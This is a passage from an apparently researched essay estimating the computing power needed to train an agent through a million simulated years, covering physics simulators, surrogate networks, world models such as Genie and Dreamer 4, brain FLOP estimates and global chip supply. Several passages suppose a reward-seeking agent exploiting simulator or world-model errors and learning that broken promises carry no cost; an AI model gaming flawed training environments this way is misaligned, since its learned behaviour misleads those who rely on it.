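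For 524,288 robots in 4,096 warehouses, Isaac-Net and the robot physics together took 0.41 seconds to simulate each step of a tenth of a second. With the packet simulator running on 32 processor threads instead, the same step would take about 34 seconds, or 83 times as long. For the network alone, the packet simulator would take 340 times as long. The team extrapolated the 34-second figure from smaller fleets and assumed perfect use of the processor. Because the packet simulator computes far more detail, they present the comparison as a measure of the extra time that detail takes, rather than as a like-for-like speed-up.

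If experience is counted in robot-years, the reference case would need about 285 GPUs with Isaac-Net or 23,500 machines with the packet simulator. The robots in the test were simple spheres, so their physics took about as little computation as possible.

### Down to the molecules

Some skills depend on how molecules behave. A chemist designing a drug and a cook working out why a sauce has split are both dealing with processes that a rigid-body simulator leaves out. The most direct way to simulate these processes is *molecular dynamics*, which treats each atom as a particle and calculates the forces its neighbours exert on it.

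Atoms in a molecule can complete a vibration in about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a simulation typically advances in timesteps of about two femtoseconds. Simulating one second therefore takes about 500 trillion timesteps, computed one after another.

D. E. Shaw Research, a New York laboratory, builds supercomputers that run only molecular dynamics simulations. Its 2021 paper *Anton 3: Twenty Microseconds of Molecular Dynamics Simulation Before Lunch* describes one of them. On a small protein in water, about 24,000 atoms in all, Anton 3 simulated roughly 200 microseconds a day, which is 430 million times slower than real time. At that rate, one simulated second would take almost fourteen years.

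Such a machine simulates two milliseconds in ten days. The reference case would need about 16 quadrillion of these machines, and its million years would consist of separate two-millisecond runs. Each run would simulate a world too small to see, far smaller than a drop of water, which contains around 5 × 10²¹ atoms.

Nobody proposes to train robots with molecular dynamics, but a system learning chemistry purely by simulated practice would often need a simulation that takes even more computation. Molecular dynamics usually replaces the quantum behaviour of electrons with fixed formulas for the forces between atoms, so it normally can't show bonds breaking.

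### Computing only what the agent looks at

Every practical simulator leaves things out. Video games, the most familiar example, draw distant trees with few polygons and don't draw the room behind the player at all. Physicists similarly use small cells near a wing and large ones far from it. In the digging task, only the pile in front of the arm is made of particles, and the terrain underneath is a ready-made surface.

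This works very well for images, because light from behind a wall doesn't reach the camera, but it works less well for causes. In the orchard from the first section, a fungus may spread among the roots for three years before a leaf turns yellow. The designer could leave the fungus out until the agent digs, and then use a formula to decide how far it has spread. But somebody must already know that formula, and it must hold for whatever the agent has done to the soil in the meantime. In such a world, an agent can't discover anything about fungus that the designer didn't put in.

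The saving also shrinks as the agent becomes more curious. A beginner may never look below the surface, but a superintelligent system trying to understand an orchard would examine soil samples under a microscope. The simulator then has to produce the fine detail after all, keep it consistent with everything the agent saw earlier, and store it in case the agent comes back.

### Coarser equations

An engineer can compute the average flow instead of following each eddy. *Lattice Boltzmann Large Eddy Simulation Model of MHD* (2016) explains that averaging the equation of motion produces a new unknown, the net push of all the eddies on the average flow, and that the equation doesn't determine its value. The simplest remedy is to treat the eddies as extra viscosity. Engineers adjust that viscosity to match flows they have measured, so the result can be badly wrong for a flow unlike those.

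How much computation a coarser method saves depends on which details it keeps. *A non-hybrid method for the PDF equations of turbulent flows* (2010) estimated that a method that keeps the full statistics of the velocity would need about a tenth of the computation of full resolution, at a friction-based Reynolds number of 1,080. Space Robotics Bench doesn't compute turbulence or air drag at all. Instead, it pushes the robot at random so that the policy learns to cope with disturbances in general.

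The 5G study shows where such random substitutes fail. Robot simulators that model network delay often draw it at random for each message. Zhang and colleagues tried this using the delays that Isaac-Net had produced. Under load, robots' reports became very out of date only about a third as often as in the packet simulator. In the detailed network, a badly placed robot has long delays repeatedly, whereas independent draws spread the long delays across the whole fleet.

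Isaac-Net reproduced these runs of bad luck, but it had errors of its own. On a narrower radio band that the team hadn't used to choose the model's settings, the typical delay was 5 to 10 per cent too short, and in two runs it was only about half as long as it should have been. Leaving out network detail measurably affected the messages, but the robots' score on this task was almost the same with every network model, including a perfect network without delays.

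This makes it hard to say in advance how much detail a world needs. An engineer with a fixed task can compare a simulator that uses little compute with one that uses more, as this team did, but there is no complete list of tasks to check for a system that is supposed to become skilled at everything.

### Networks that imitate a solver

A neural network can also learn to stand in for an expensive solver. The solver first runs for a while and records pairs of states, the world now and the world slightly later. The network trains on these pairs until it can predict the later state from the earlier one, and it then replaces the solver, usually with longer timesteps or larger cells. (World models that generate video learn in a related way, but from recordings.)

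Suppose a network needs 1,000 hours of digging as training data. At 0.8 times real time, one GPU running the solver produces that in 52 days. The reference case covers a million simulated years, or almost nine billion hours, so the solver would compute only about one hour in nine million, and its computing time would hardly matter.

Measured gains are smaller than one might expect from this arithmetic, because the network also takes time to run. *Machine learning–accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a network trained to correct a coarse solver for two-dimensional turbulence. The combination was as accurate as an ordinary solver with cells eight to ten times finer in each dimension, and ran 40 to 80 times faster. The same speedup would bring digging from 0.8 to between 32 and 64 times real time, which is still slower than the rigid-body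 tasks.

Published speed-ups may also be overstated. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver. In 60 of them, the comparison solver was weak, for instance because it was slowed by a needlessly fine resolution.

The more basic problem is that a network is reliable only near its training data. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest hurricanes from the training data of a weather network. The network then predicted that the most intense storms would be weaker than they were. It did better when its training data included such storms from another ocean basin, so it could transfer what it had learned from one place to another but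 couldn't extrapolate to storms stronger than any it was trained on.

A learning agent makes this worse, because it changes its behaviour in search of reward. If the imitation wrongly lets a scoop pass through wet soil without resistance, an agent with a million years of practice will probably discover the error and build its technique around it. It helps to run the original solver on the states the agent actually reaches and retrain the network on the results, but this brings back some of the heavy computation, especially when the agent keeps finding new things to do.

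### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find their result with substantially less computing than it takes to go through all the steps. The motion of an ideal planet around a star is reducible, since a formula gives its position in a million years with about as little computing as its position tomorrow.

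Wolfram's favourite examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for determining the next colour. Under rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern that looks random, and the only known way to find its thousandth row was to compute the rows before it. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram later claimed that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, which would make irreducibility widespread in nature.

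Part of this has been proved. Hartmanis and Stearns showed in 1965 that some problems can't be solved in far fewer than a certain number of steps. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256, can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every computer program. Neary and Woods showed in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If a widely believed conjecture is right, even an enormous number of parallel processors can't make long runs of Rule 110 very short.

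These proofs concern the hardest starting patterns, and a typical pattern may be easier. Wolfram had no proof for Rule 30, and in 2019 he offered a $10,000 prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing its central column. His wider claim about nature is a conjecture, and it would be hard even to state as a theorem because it depends on which processes count as "obviously simple" and on what an observer wants to know about them.

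How much computation a simulation needs depends greatly on what the observer wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, grouped the cells of elementary cellular automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks obey. They found such rules for most of the 256 automata, including Rule 110. There is no shortcut for predicting Rule 110's individual cells, but some of its large-scale behaviour follows a rule that is easy to compute. Similarly, the pressure and temperature of a gas obey a short formula, although its molecules collide in very complicated ways.

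Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a chip may still run them faster than nature does, and a million copies can run side by side. The limit matters most when simulating a single long life, where a simulator would have to skip decades to keep up. An agent in the orchard needs to know how a tree pruned in year 12 bears fruit in year 40, but not which apple will fall on which day. The general theory doesn't establish whether an accurate rule could predict the later harvest with little computation, because the answer depends on how apple trees grow.

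## Worlds generated by neural networks

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, so it needs no hand-written physics. For example, nobody can write down how a pruned apple tree will bear fruit decades later, but recordings of enough orchards would contain part of the answer. A world model resembles the networks that imitate a solver, but it can train on video of the real world, which shows how cloth, mud and people behave.

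### From recordings to a world

The training data are videos in which each frame comes with the action that the player or robot took at that moment. The network receives the frames so far and the latest action, and predicts the next frame. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the recorded frame.

To use the trained network as a simulator, a program gives it an opening image and an action. The network predicts the next frame, the program adds that frame to the history, and the agent picks another action. This loop repeats, so everything the agent sees after the opening image comes from the network.

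If several things could happen next, a network that predicts the frame in one go tends to produce a blurred average of them. Many current models avoid this through *diffusion*. During training, the program mixes each frame with random noise:

corrupted frame = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × real frame

At τ = 0 the frame is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is clean. The network learns to recover the real frame from the corrupted one, the history and the action. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over several passes, producing one of the possible next frames.

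Each pass is a full run of the network, so the number of passes largely determines the speed. Typical diffusion models take 64 or more. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind model that takes four. They trained it to match the result of two smaller cleaning steps with one large step, and its image quality with four passes came close to that with 64.

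Because each prediction becomes input for the next, small errors can build up until the generated world is no longer coherent. Dreamer 4 therefore adds a little noise to its own past frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

### Drawing frames or predicting states

DeepMind's Genie models generate every frame of the world as an image. The Dreamer models, which Danijar Hafner has developed over several generations, instead use an encoder network to turn each recorded image into a much shorter list of numbers, then predict how that list changes. During practice, the policy takes this list as input and another small network estimates the reward from it, so the program only needs to generate images when a researcher wants to see them.

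Compression can save an enormous amount of computing. A rough estimate for networks of this type is

FLOP per simulated second ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per frame × passes per frame × frames per second

The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the future has 1.6 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. It represents each frame with 256 tokens, which are packets of numbers that the network processes as units. It makes four passes per frame and generates 20 frames per simulated second, which takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

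A hypothetical model with 200 million parameters could compress the whole state into one token and update it in a single pass. At 20 updates per simulated second, it would need 8 × 10⁹ FLOP for each simulated second, about 8,000 times less. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100, could run many copies of this world at a combined 12,500 times real time. The reference case would then take about 2,900 GPUs, not counting the policy and the learning. If each update takes a millisecond, one copy runs at 50 times real time.

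A state that small has to leave a lot out. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 4's predecessor, which played the video game Minecraft from images of 64 by 64 pixels and received its inventory as separate data. These inputs were enough for the hard task of finding diamonds, which every agent trained in Minecraft did within 100 million steps of play, or about 1,400 hours, without learning from any human recordings.

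Dreamer 4 also predicts compressed states, but it works from images of 640 by 360 pixels and has to keep far more of the detail in them. Its states are therefore larger and slower to predict. It runs at 21 frames per second on one H100, barely faster than real time, since Minecraft runs at 20.

### The Genie models

In November 2024, Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft generated frame by frame. Players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground found themselves in a new world afterwards (Willison, 2024). Genie 2 followed a month later and partly fixed this. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*, it produced 360p video and needed a few moments to generate each frame. It had a theoretical limit of 60 seconds, but often went wrong much earlier.

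Genie 3 was the first Genie model to run in real time. It lets a user create a world with a line of text. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports 24 frames per second at 720p, while Google DeepMind's later product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives 20 to 24. The worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can draw on frames it generated up to a minute earlier. In one example, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same when the camera returns to them.

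The newest version is Genie 4, which Google announced in October 2026 and opened to its top-tier subscribers in November. It adds sound, spoken dialogue and more convincing collisions and airflow. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the length of its worlds as "a few minutes", The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports two minutes, and Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites the official model page for a figure of about one minute. The shorter figures fit better with Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, which recommends the older Genie 3 to users who want longer runs and announces an increase in Genie 3's limit from 60 seconds to three minutes. Fifteen months of progress have improved the quality of the simulated worlds more than how long they last.

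A world that runs in real time has a serial speed-up of 1, so the reference case needs 36.5 million sessions at once. In the TechCrunch article *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, DeepMind's Shlomi Fruchter said sessions were so short at the time because "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours". Taken literally, this means the reference case needs 36.5 million chips for ten days. For comparison, the floating satellite simulation needed 67 GPUs and the lunar soil simulation needed 46 million.

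The estimate is rough. Fruchter was explaining a product limit to a reporter and may have simplified. Hafner and colleagues write that models of this kind often need many GPUs for a single scene, and at four chips per session the total would be 146 million. Better software could lower the total. Changes to Dreamer 4's design raised its speed on one GPU from 0.8 to 21 frames per second, mostly by cutting the number of passes and by comparing frames with the distant past in only a few of the network's layers.

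By the formula above, a single Dreamer 4 session uses only an estimated 7 per cent of an H100's theoretical arithmetic speed. If one GPU could generate many worlds at once and use all of that speed, the reference case would need about 2.4 million H100s instead of 35 million. No real program can do this, partly because each world's history takes up memory and has to be read again for every frame.

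At three minutes per session, a million years of experience would take about 175 billion sessions. An agent could practise opening a door or crossing a street in that time, but one learning to keep an orchard would never see a seedling grow.

### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Hafner and colleagues tested whether an agent, Dreamer 4, could learn a long task entirely inside a world model. The task was to get a diamond in Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making tools, mining stone and iron, smelting the iron, making better tools and digging deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier agents had learned to do this by playing the game, but Dreamer 4 had to learn from recordings alone, as a robot might if running a half-trained policy were too dangerous.

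The recordings came from OpenAI, which had paid people to play. They contain 2,541 hours of video with every key press and mouse movement, plus a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe. Training had three phases:

1. **Learning the world.** The encoder learned to compress the video, and the world model learned to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the player's actions.
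2. **Imitating the players.** The same network learned to predict what a player would do next when pursuing a given task, and whether a reward would follow. There were 20 tasks, with rewards taken from the event log.
3. **Practising in the model.** Each practice run started from a moment in the recordings. From there the policy chose the actions, the world model generated the consequences, and the learned reward network scored them. A further network estimated the total reward still to come, so a run could end before the task did. Actions that turned out better than expected became more likely, and the rest less likely.

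In the third phase, the team froze the world model and changed only the policy and the estimate of future reward. They also kept the agent's goals from biasing the simulated world. The part of the network that predicts the world has no access to the agent's task, and it was trained on an even sample of the recordings, while the imitation data came only from successful stretches of play. If it had been trained on too many successes, it would have predicted good outcomes too often, such as an agent finding iron when it dug.

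Each agent then played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next. It obtained a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and diamonds in 0.7 per cent.

The full agent had higher success rates than the same agent without the third phase, practice inside the model, and it reached each milestone sooner. The practice generally helped more with the harder milestones. Since everything else was equal, the policy must have learned something from the imagined experience that it had not learned from copying people.

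Agents that only imitated people did worse. OpenAI's VPT was trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, labelled with a network's guesses at the players' actions. It made sticks in 53 per cent of episodes but rarely got further. The Dreamer 4 team also built an agent from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on far more text and images than Dreamer 4, and it reached the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of episodes.

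Live play still works better where it is possible. A version of VPT that played 194,000 hours of the real game after its imitation training learned to make diamond pickaxes, and Dreamer 4's predecessor found diamonds without any recordings, though with simplified controls for crafting. Dreamer 4's seven diamonds in a thousand hours are a proof of concept. Its model runs at 1.05 times the speed of the game, so it saves almost no time unless many copies run at once, but it let the agent practice without the game.

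### Robots and cars

Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4 on recordings of a robot arm. People could then steer an arm generated by the model in real time to flip a bowl, press a ball onto a plate or move a towel, which the rigid-body simulators in the earlier sections can't simulate without a separate solver. This experiment produced convincing video but no policy for a real arm.

Google's robot experiment with Genie 4 also took place only on screen. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie as captions while Genie generated the world. Mynavi News describes one result, in which Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo plays checkers. A caption can prompt a video model to show a hand moving a piece, but it doesn't provide the motor commands a physical hand would need to do so.

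Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the most prominent user of such worlds outside the laboratory. The Free Press Journal reports, citing Wikipedia, that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 as the basis for its own driving model. Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, confirm that Genie has helped Waymo simulate highly realistic roads. Generated roads are attractive because they can contain dangers that a fleet meets once in millions of miles. Nvidia has a similar product, Cosmos, which The AZB's *British Startup Trains Robot Freddo to Learn Skills in Minutes* describes as a world model that helps robots predict how their surroundings may change. The realism of generated roads doesn't show that a car drives better after practising on them. Showing that would require testing the same car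 on real streets, with and without the practice.

A physical robot did learn this way in an older experiment, DayDreamer (2022), by Hafner, Philipp Wu and others. A four-legged robot began on its back with an untrained policy. As it moved, a computer kept updating a small world model from its sensor data and trained the policy in the model's compressed states. Within about an hour the robot could roll over, stand up and walk. The model only had to cover one body on one floor, and new data from the robot continually corrected it. A system that spent a million years inside a generated world would need a model that covered more than this, and it would not have a constant supply of real data to correct that model.

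### What the models get wrong

The best-known fault is that objects can change while they are out of view. A physics simulator stores a cup's position whether or not the cup is visible. A model like Genie 3 has no stored list of objects, only the frames it has already produced, so a cup that last appeared too many frames ago may come back as a bowl or not at all. Dreamer 4's history covers 9.6 seconds. Items in its inventory sometimes change or become unclear, which matters in a task that consists largely of collecting items. Google DeepMind warns that objects in Genie 4 can drift as a simulation gets longer or after several edits.

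Contact is a harder problem for robots. A video of a thumb pressing lightly on a cup looks almost the same as one of a thumb pressing hard, so a model trained on video can learn little about the force applied. Images also don't give a robot the touch signals it would use to adjust its grip. Hafner and colleagues point out that the controls in Genie 3 consist of camera movements and one general "interact" button, so an agent there couldn't even try to adjust its grip. Google still lists intricate physical interactions among Genie's open problems.

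Hafner and colleagues tested how accurate such worlds are by having a person play inside several Minecraft models. The player started from the same image in each and attempted 16 tasks, such as building a three-by-three wall of planks or riding a boat. The table adds the number of H100s the reference case would need at each model's measured speed.

| World model | History | Frames per second | Tasks completed | GPUs for the reference case |
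|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 0.8 s | 2 | not tested | 365 million |
| Oasis, large version | 1.6 s | about 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 | 146 million |
| Oasis, small version | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 | 36.5 million |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 | 35 million |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 | 17 million |

Lucid-v1 is the fastest model but is useless for practice, because its world either ignored the player's actions or became incoherent. The test was small, with sixteen tasks chosen by the winning model's developers, but that model won by a wide margin.

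Automatic measures are more common. One type starts the model from a recording that wasn't in its training data, gives it the player's actual actions, and compares the generated frames with the real ones. Another, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of many generated clips with those of many real clips, and lower is better. Dreamer 4's design changes lowered this distance from 306 to 57. Both types can miss important errors. Hafner and colleagues compared 16 frames (0.8 seconds of play) at a time, so a house that vanishes while the player's back is turned for ten seconds may hardly affect the score. If a cup slips from a grip that should have held it, only a few pixels might change.

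The third kind of error appears when an agent does something the people in the recordings didn't do. When a player placed a few blocks in the large version of Oasis, the model soon added big structures that nobody had built, presumably because people who place a few blocks usually place more.

Dreamer 4 could apply what it had learned about the controls to places where it had video but no record of actions, but it needed video of a place to generate it well. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but withheld most of the records of key presses and mouse movements. With 100 hours of these records instead of 2,541, the model still achieved 85 per cent of the possible gain in pixel accuracy from knowing the actions. They then kept the video but withheld all actions from two regions of the game, a lava-filled underworld and a land of black towers, and the model achieved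 76 per cent of the gain there. A model trained without any video of the underworld generated it poorly.

An agent seeking reward may learn to exploit such gaps, as it may with networks that imitate a solver. Dreamer 4 counters this with a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the way people played. The penalty keeps practice where the model is reliable, but it also discourages the agent from trying anything that no human player would have done, however long it practises.

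## The computing power the learner itself needs

The world is only one of the three terms in the bill for a simulated second. The agent also has to decide what to do, and a simpler form of the rule for world models gives the approximate cost:

FLOP per simulated second ≈ 2 × parameters × inputs processed per second

The network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each input, which is a set of sensor readings in a simple policy or a token in a larger model.

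To convert this into hardware, assume that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. Large networks can keep a chip that busy, though small ones often can't. The reference case has 36.5 million simulated seconds per real second, so

H100s needed = 36.5 million × FLOP per simulated second ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴)

### A walking policy, a robot model and a brain

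A million parameters are plenty for a policy that makes a four-legged robot walk. At 50 decisions a second, such a policy needs 10⁸ FLOP per simulated second, and the reference case needs nine chips. Even if it needed ten times as many, simulating the world would still take far more computing power than making the agent's decisions, since the physics of the Shadow Hand alone needed about 14,600 GPUs.

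An agent that must look at a kitchen and follow the instruction "put the blue cup in the dishwasher" needs a much larger network. Suppose the network has 7 billion parameters and processes the scene ten times a second, using 250 tokens each time. It then processes 2,500 tokens per simulated second, which takes 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP. The reference case would need 3.2 million chips, over 200 times as many as the hand's physics. Of the robot worlds in the earlier sections, only the most demanding, such as lunar soil and Genie 3, would need more computing power than this agent.

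A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running an agent at that rate for a million simulated years would take 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Doing this in ten days would require 91 million GPUs, twice the number needed to simulate the lunar soil. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s doesn't depend entirely on neuroscience, because a network of 200 billion parameters processing 2,500 tokens a second would also need that much computing power.

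One brain-scale agent running at ordinary speed needs two and a half chips, so the 91 million chips could run 36.5 million agents in parallel, but each would get only ten days of experience. Giving each agent more experience in the same time would require splitting its computation across more chips.

### Where the figure for the brain comes from

Neurons don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. The usual source for an estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software.

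His main method counts signals. When a neuron fires, an electrical spike travels along its fibre to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The estimate takes four steps:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for it. One study that Carlsmith cites found that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
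3. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.
4. If a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, each one costs a single FLOP.

The total so far is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's full range goes up to 10¹⁷, which allows for a hundred times as much computation to cover learning, determining whether each neuron fires, and more complicated synapses. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹.

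Experts disagree about this mostly because they start from different assumptions. Some assume a simple model of the neuron is enough until they see evidence that more detail matters, while others assume all the biology matters until they see evidence that some of it can be left out. Neither side has much evidence. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

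The result is sensitive to small modelling choices. One estimate that Carlsmith reviews uses a lower bound of 40 FLOP for modelling how a synapse's response to a spike rises and fades. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that copying a brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse network model to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

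A different method, scaling up from the retina, gives some support to the low end. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second, and from this he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

All these numbers are estimates of how much computing power might be *enough*. A cleverly designed machine could manage with less, as Carlsmith points out. A machine with plenty of FLOP/s could still fail if it has too little memory or moves data too slowly between its parts.

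In the reference case, the range matters more than the central figure. The agent needs about 900,000 chips at 10¹³ FLOP/s, 9.1 billion at 10¹⁷, and 91 trillion at 10²¹.

A superintelligent system might also need far more than one brain's worth of computing. The definition given by Genewein and colleagues requires it to do in one year what takes tens of thousands of experts ten years. With no gain in efficiency, matching even 10,000 such experts would take 100,000 brain-scale agents. If these agents divided the million years of experience among themselves, each would live through ten years, and the total computation would be the same as for one agent living through all of them. If the whole system had to process every simulated second, the total would be 100,000 times higher.

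### The chips that exist

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on their theoretical speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

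The table compares these figures with a million years of each agent's thinking, without any learning.

| Agent | H100s for ten days | Compared with chips running at the end of 2025 | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | 9 | less than a millionth | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1/160,000 |
| Robot model | 3.2 million | a fifth | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 times |
| Brain-scale agent | 91 million | 5.7 times | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 63 times |

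The comparison with Grok 4 makes the reference case look a little more feasible than it is, because large training runs usually last months. Repeating Grok 4's training in ten days would take about 1.4 million H100s.

At the end of 2025, no single AI developer had quite enough computing power for the robot model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. At that pace, it would have passed the 3.2 million needed around the middle of 2026, but using all of it for the simulation would have meant shutting down ChatGPT for ten days.

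A single site would take longer to reach 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it stood at about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. At that rate, one site would reach 3.2 million around the middle of 2027. The size of a single site matters only if the copies have to pool what they learn at short intervals, because independent copies can run in any number of buildings.

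The world has too few AI chips to run the brain-scale agent, so the date when it could run depends on global growth. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. If the number of chips running worldwide grew from 16 million at that rate, it would reach 91 million towards the end of 2027, which would be just enough for the simulation if it used every one of them. If OpenAI somehow kept quadrupling its chip count, it would have that many to itself about a year later.

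These dates look optimistic because of how much the chips would cost. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100, 91 million of them cost $2.3 trillion, although newer chips do the same work for less. Epoch AI expects the world's annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world economic output. It argues that the leading developers can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of existing capacity, but can't grow at the same pace after that unless AI transforms the economy. Epoch AI also reports that growth in the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since.

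Estimates based on total computation instead of the number of chips give similar dates. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (uncertainty range: four- to sixfold). If growth continues at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, training runs would match the robot model's total around the beginning of 2026 and the brain-scale agent's between late 2027 and mid-2028. Developers rarely disclose such figures now, so a run of the robot model's size may already have happened.

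Better algorithms could make all this possible sooner. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that software improvements alone cut the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability about threefold a year. After two years at this rate, a model as capable as the robot model would need about 350,000 chips instead of 3.2 million. The trend's implications for a brain-scale agent are less clear, because there is no existing program to improve. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that more advanced systems may need much more computing, which would cancel some of the gain.

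### What learning adds

An agent that only acts doesn't get any better. To learn from a recorded experience, the usual algorithm runs the network forward on it once more, compares the output with what would have been better, and then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Each example therefore costs about three times as much to learn from as to act on:

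acting and learning = acting × (1 + 3 × number of times each experience is used)

If the agent uses all its experience once, it needs four times as much computing power. The walking policy then needs 37 chips, the robot model 13 million and the brain-scale agent 365 million. At the same 2.6-fold growth, the number of chips running worldwide would reach 365 million in spring 2029.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms go over each batch of experience several times. Five times would multiply the cost of acting by sixteen.

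An agent could also save computation by learning from only part of its experience. If it trained on one second in ten, learning would add only 30 per cent to the computation needed for acting. This would probably lose little if the experience were mostly uneventful, like a night watchman's. But the agent would need some way to tell which seconds matter, and it would still need computation to act during the rest.

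Multiplying the brain-scale agent's computation by four may count learning twice, because Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s already includes the changes in synapses as the brain works. A machine that learned with as little computation as a brain seems to use would still need about 91 million chips, but nobody knows how to build one. Carlsmith warns against reading his estimate as the computation needed to *create* a capable system. One image classifier he mentions took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the 10¹⁰ it uses to label a picture.

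### A village of a hundred people

So far, each agent has been alone in its simulation. The orchard keeper from the first section would also have to hire pickers, haggle with buyers and argue with a neighbour about water. To practise any of this, it needs simulated people who respond as real people would.

If each member of a village of a hundred, including the agent, takes as much computing as a brain, the village needs a hundred times as much as one brain. The reference case then needs 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP and 9.1 billion chips, not counting learning. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world would have that many chips in 2032.

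The builders could cut this back to 91 million by making every villager a copy of the agent. All hundred lives would then count as the agent's experience, so 10,000 years of village life would provide a million years of it. An agent trained this way would learn a great deal about dealing with copies of itself, but it might not learn to deal with someone different, such as a suspicious farmer.

They could also use much smaller networks for the neighbours. A language model with 7 billion parameters that processes ten tokens of speech a second needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per simulated second. A hundred of these, talking without a break, would add only about 1.3 million chips to the reference case. But as with the networks that imitate a solver, the agent would learn the imitation's mistakes. If the simulated neighbours forgive every broken promise, an agent that spends a million years in the village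 will learn that breaking promises has no consequences.

### One lifetime, and all of evolution

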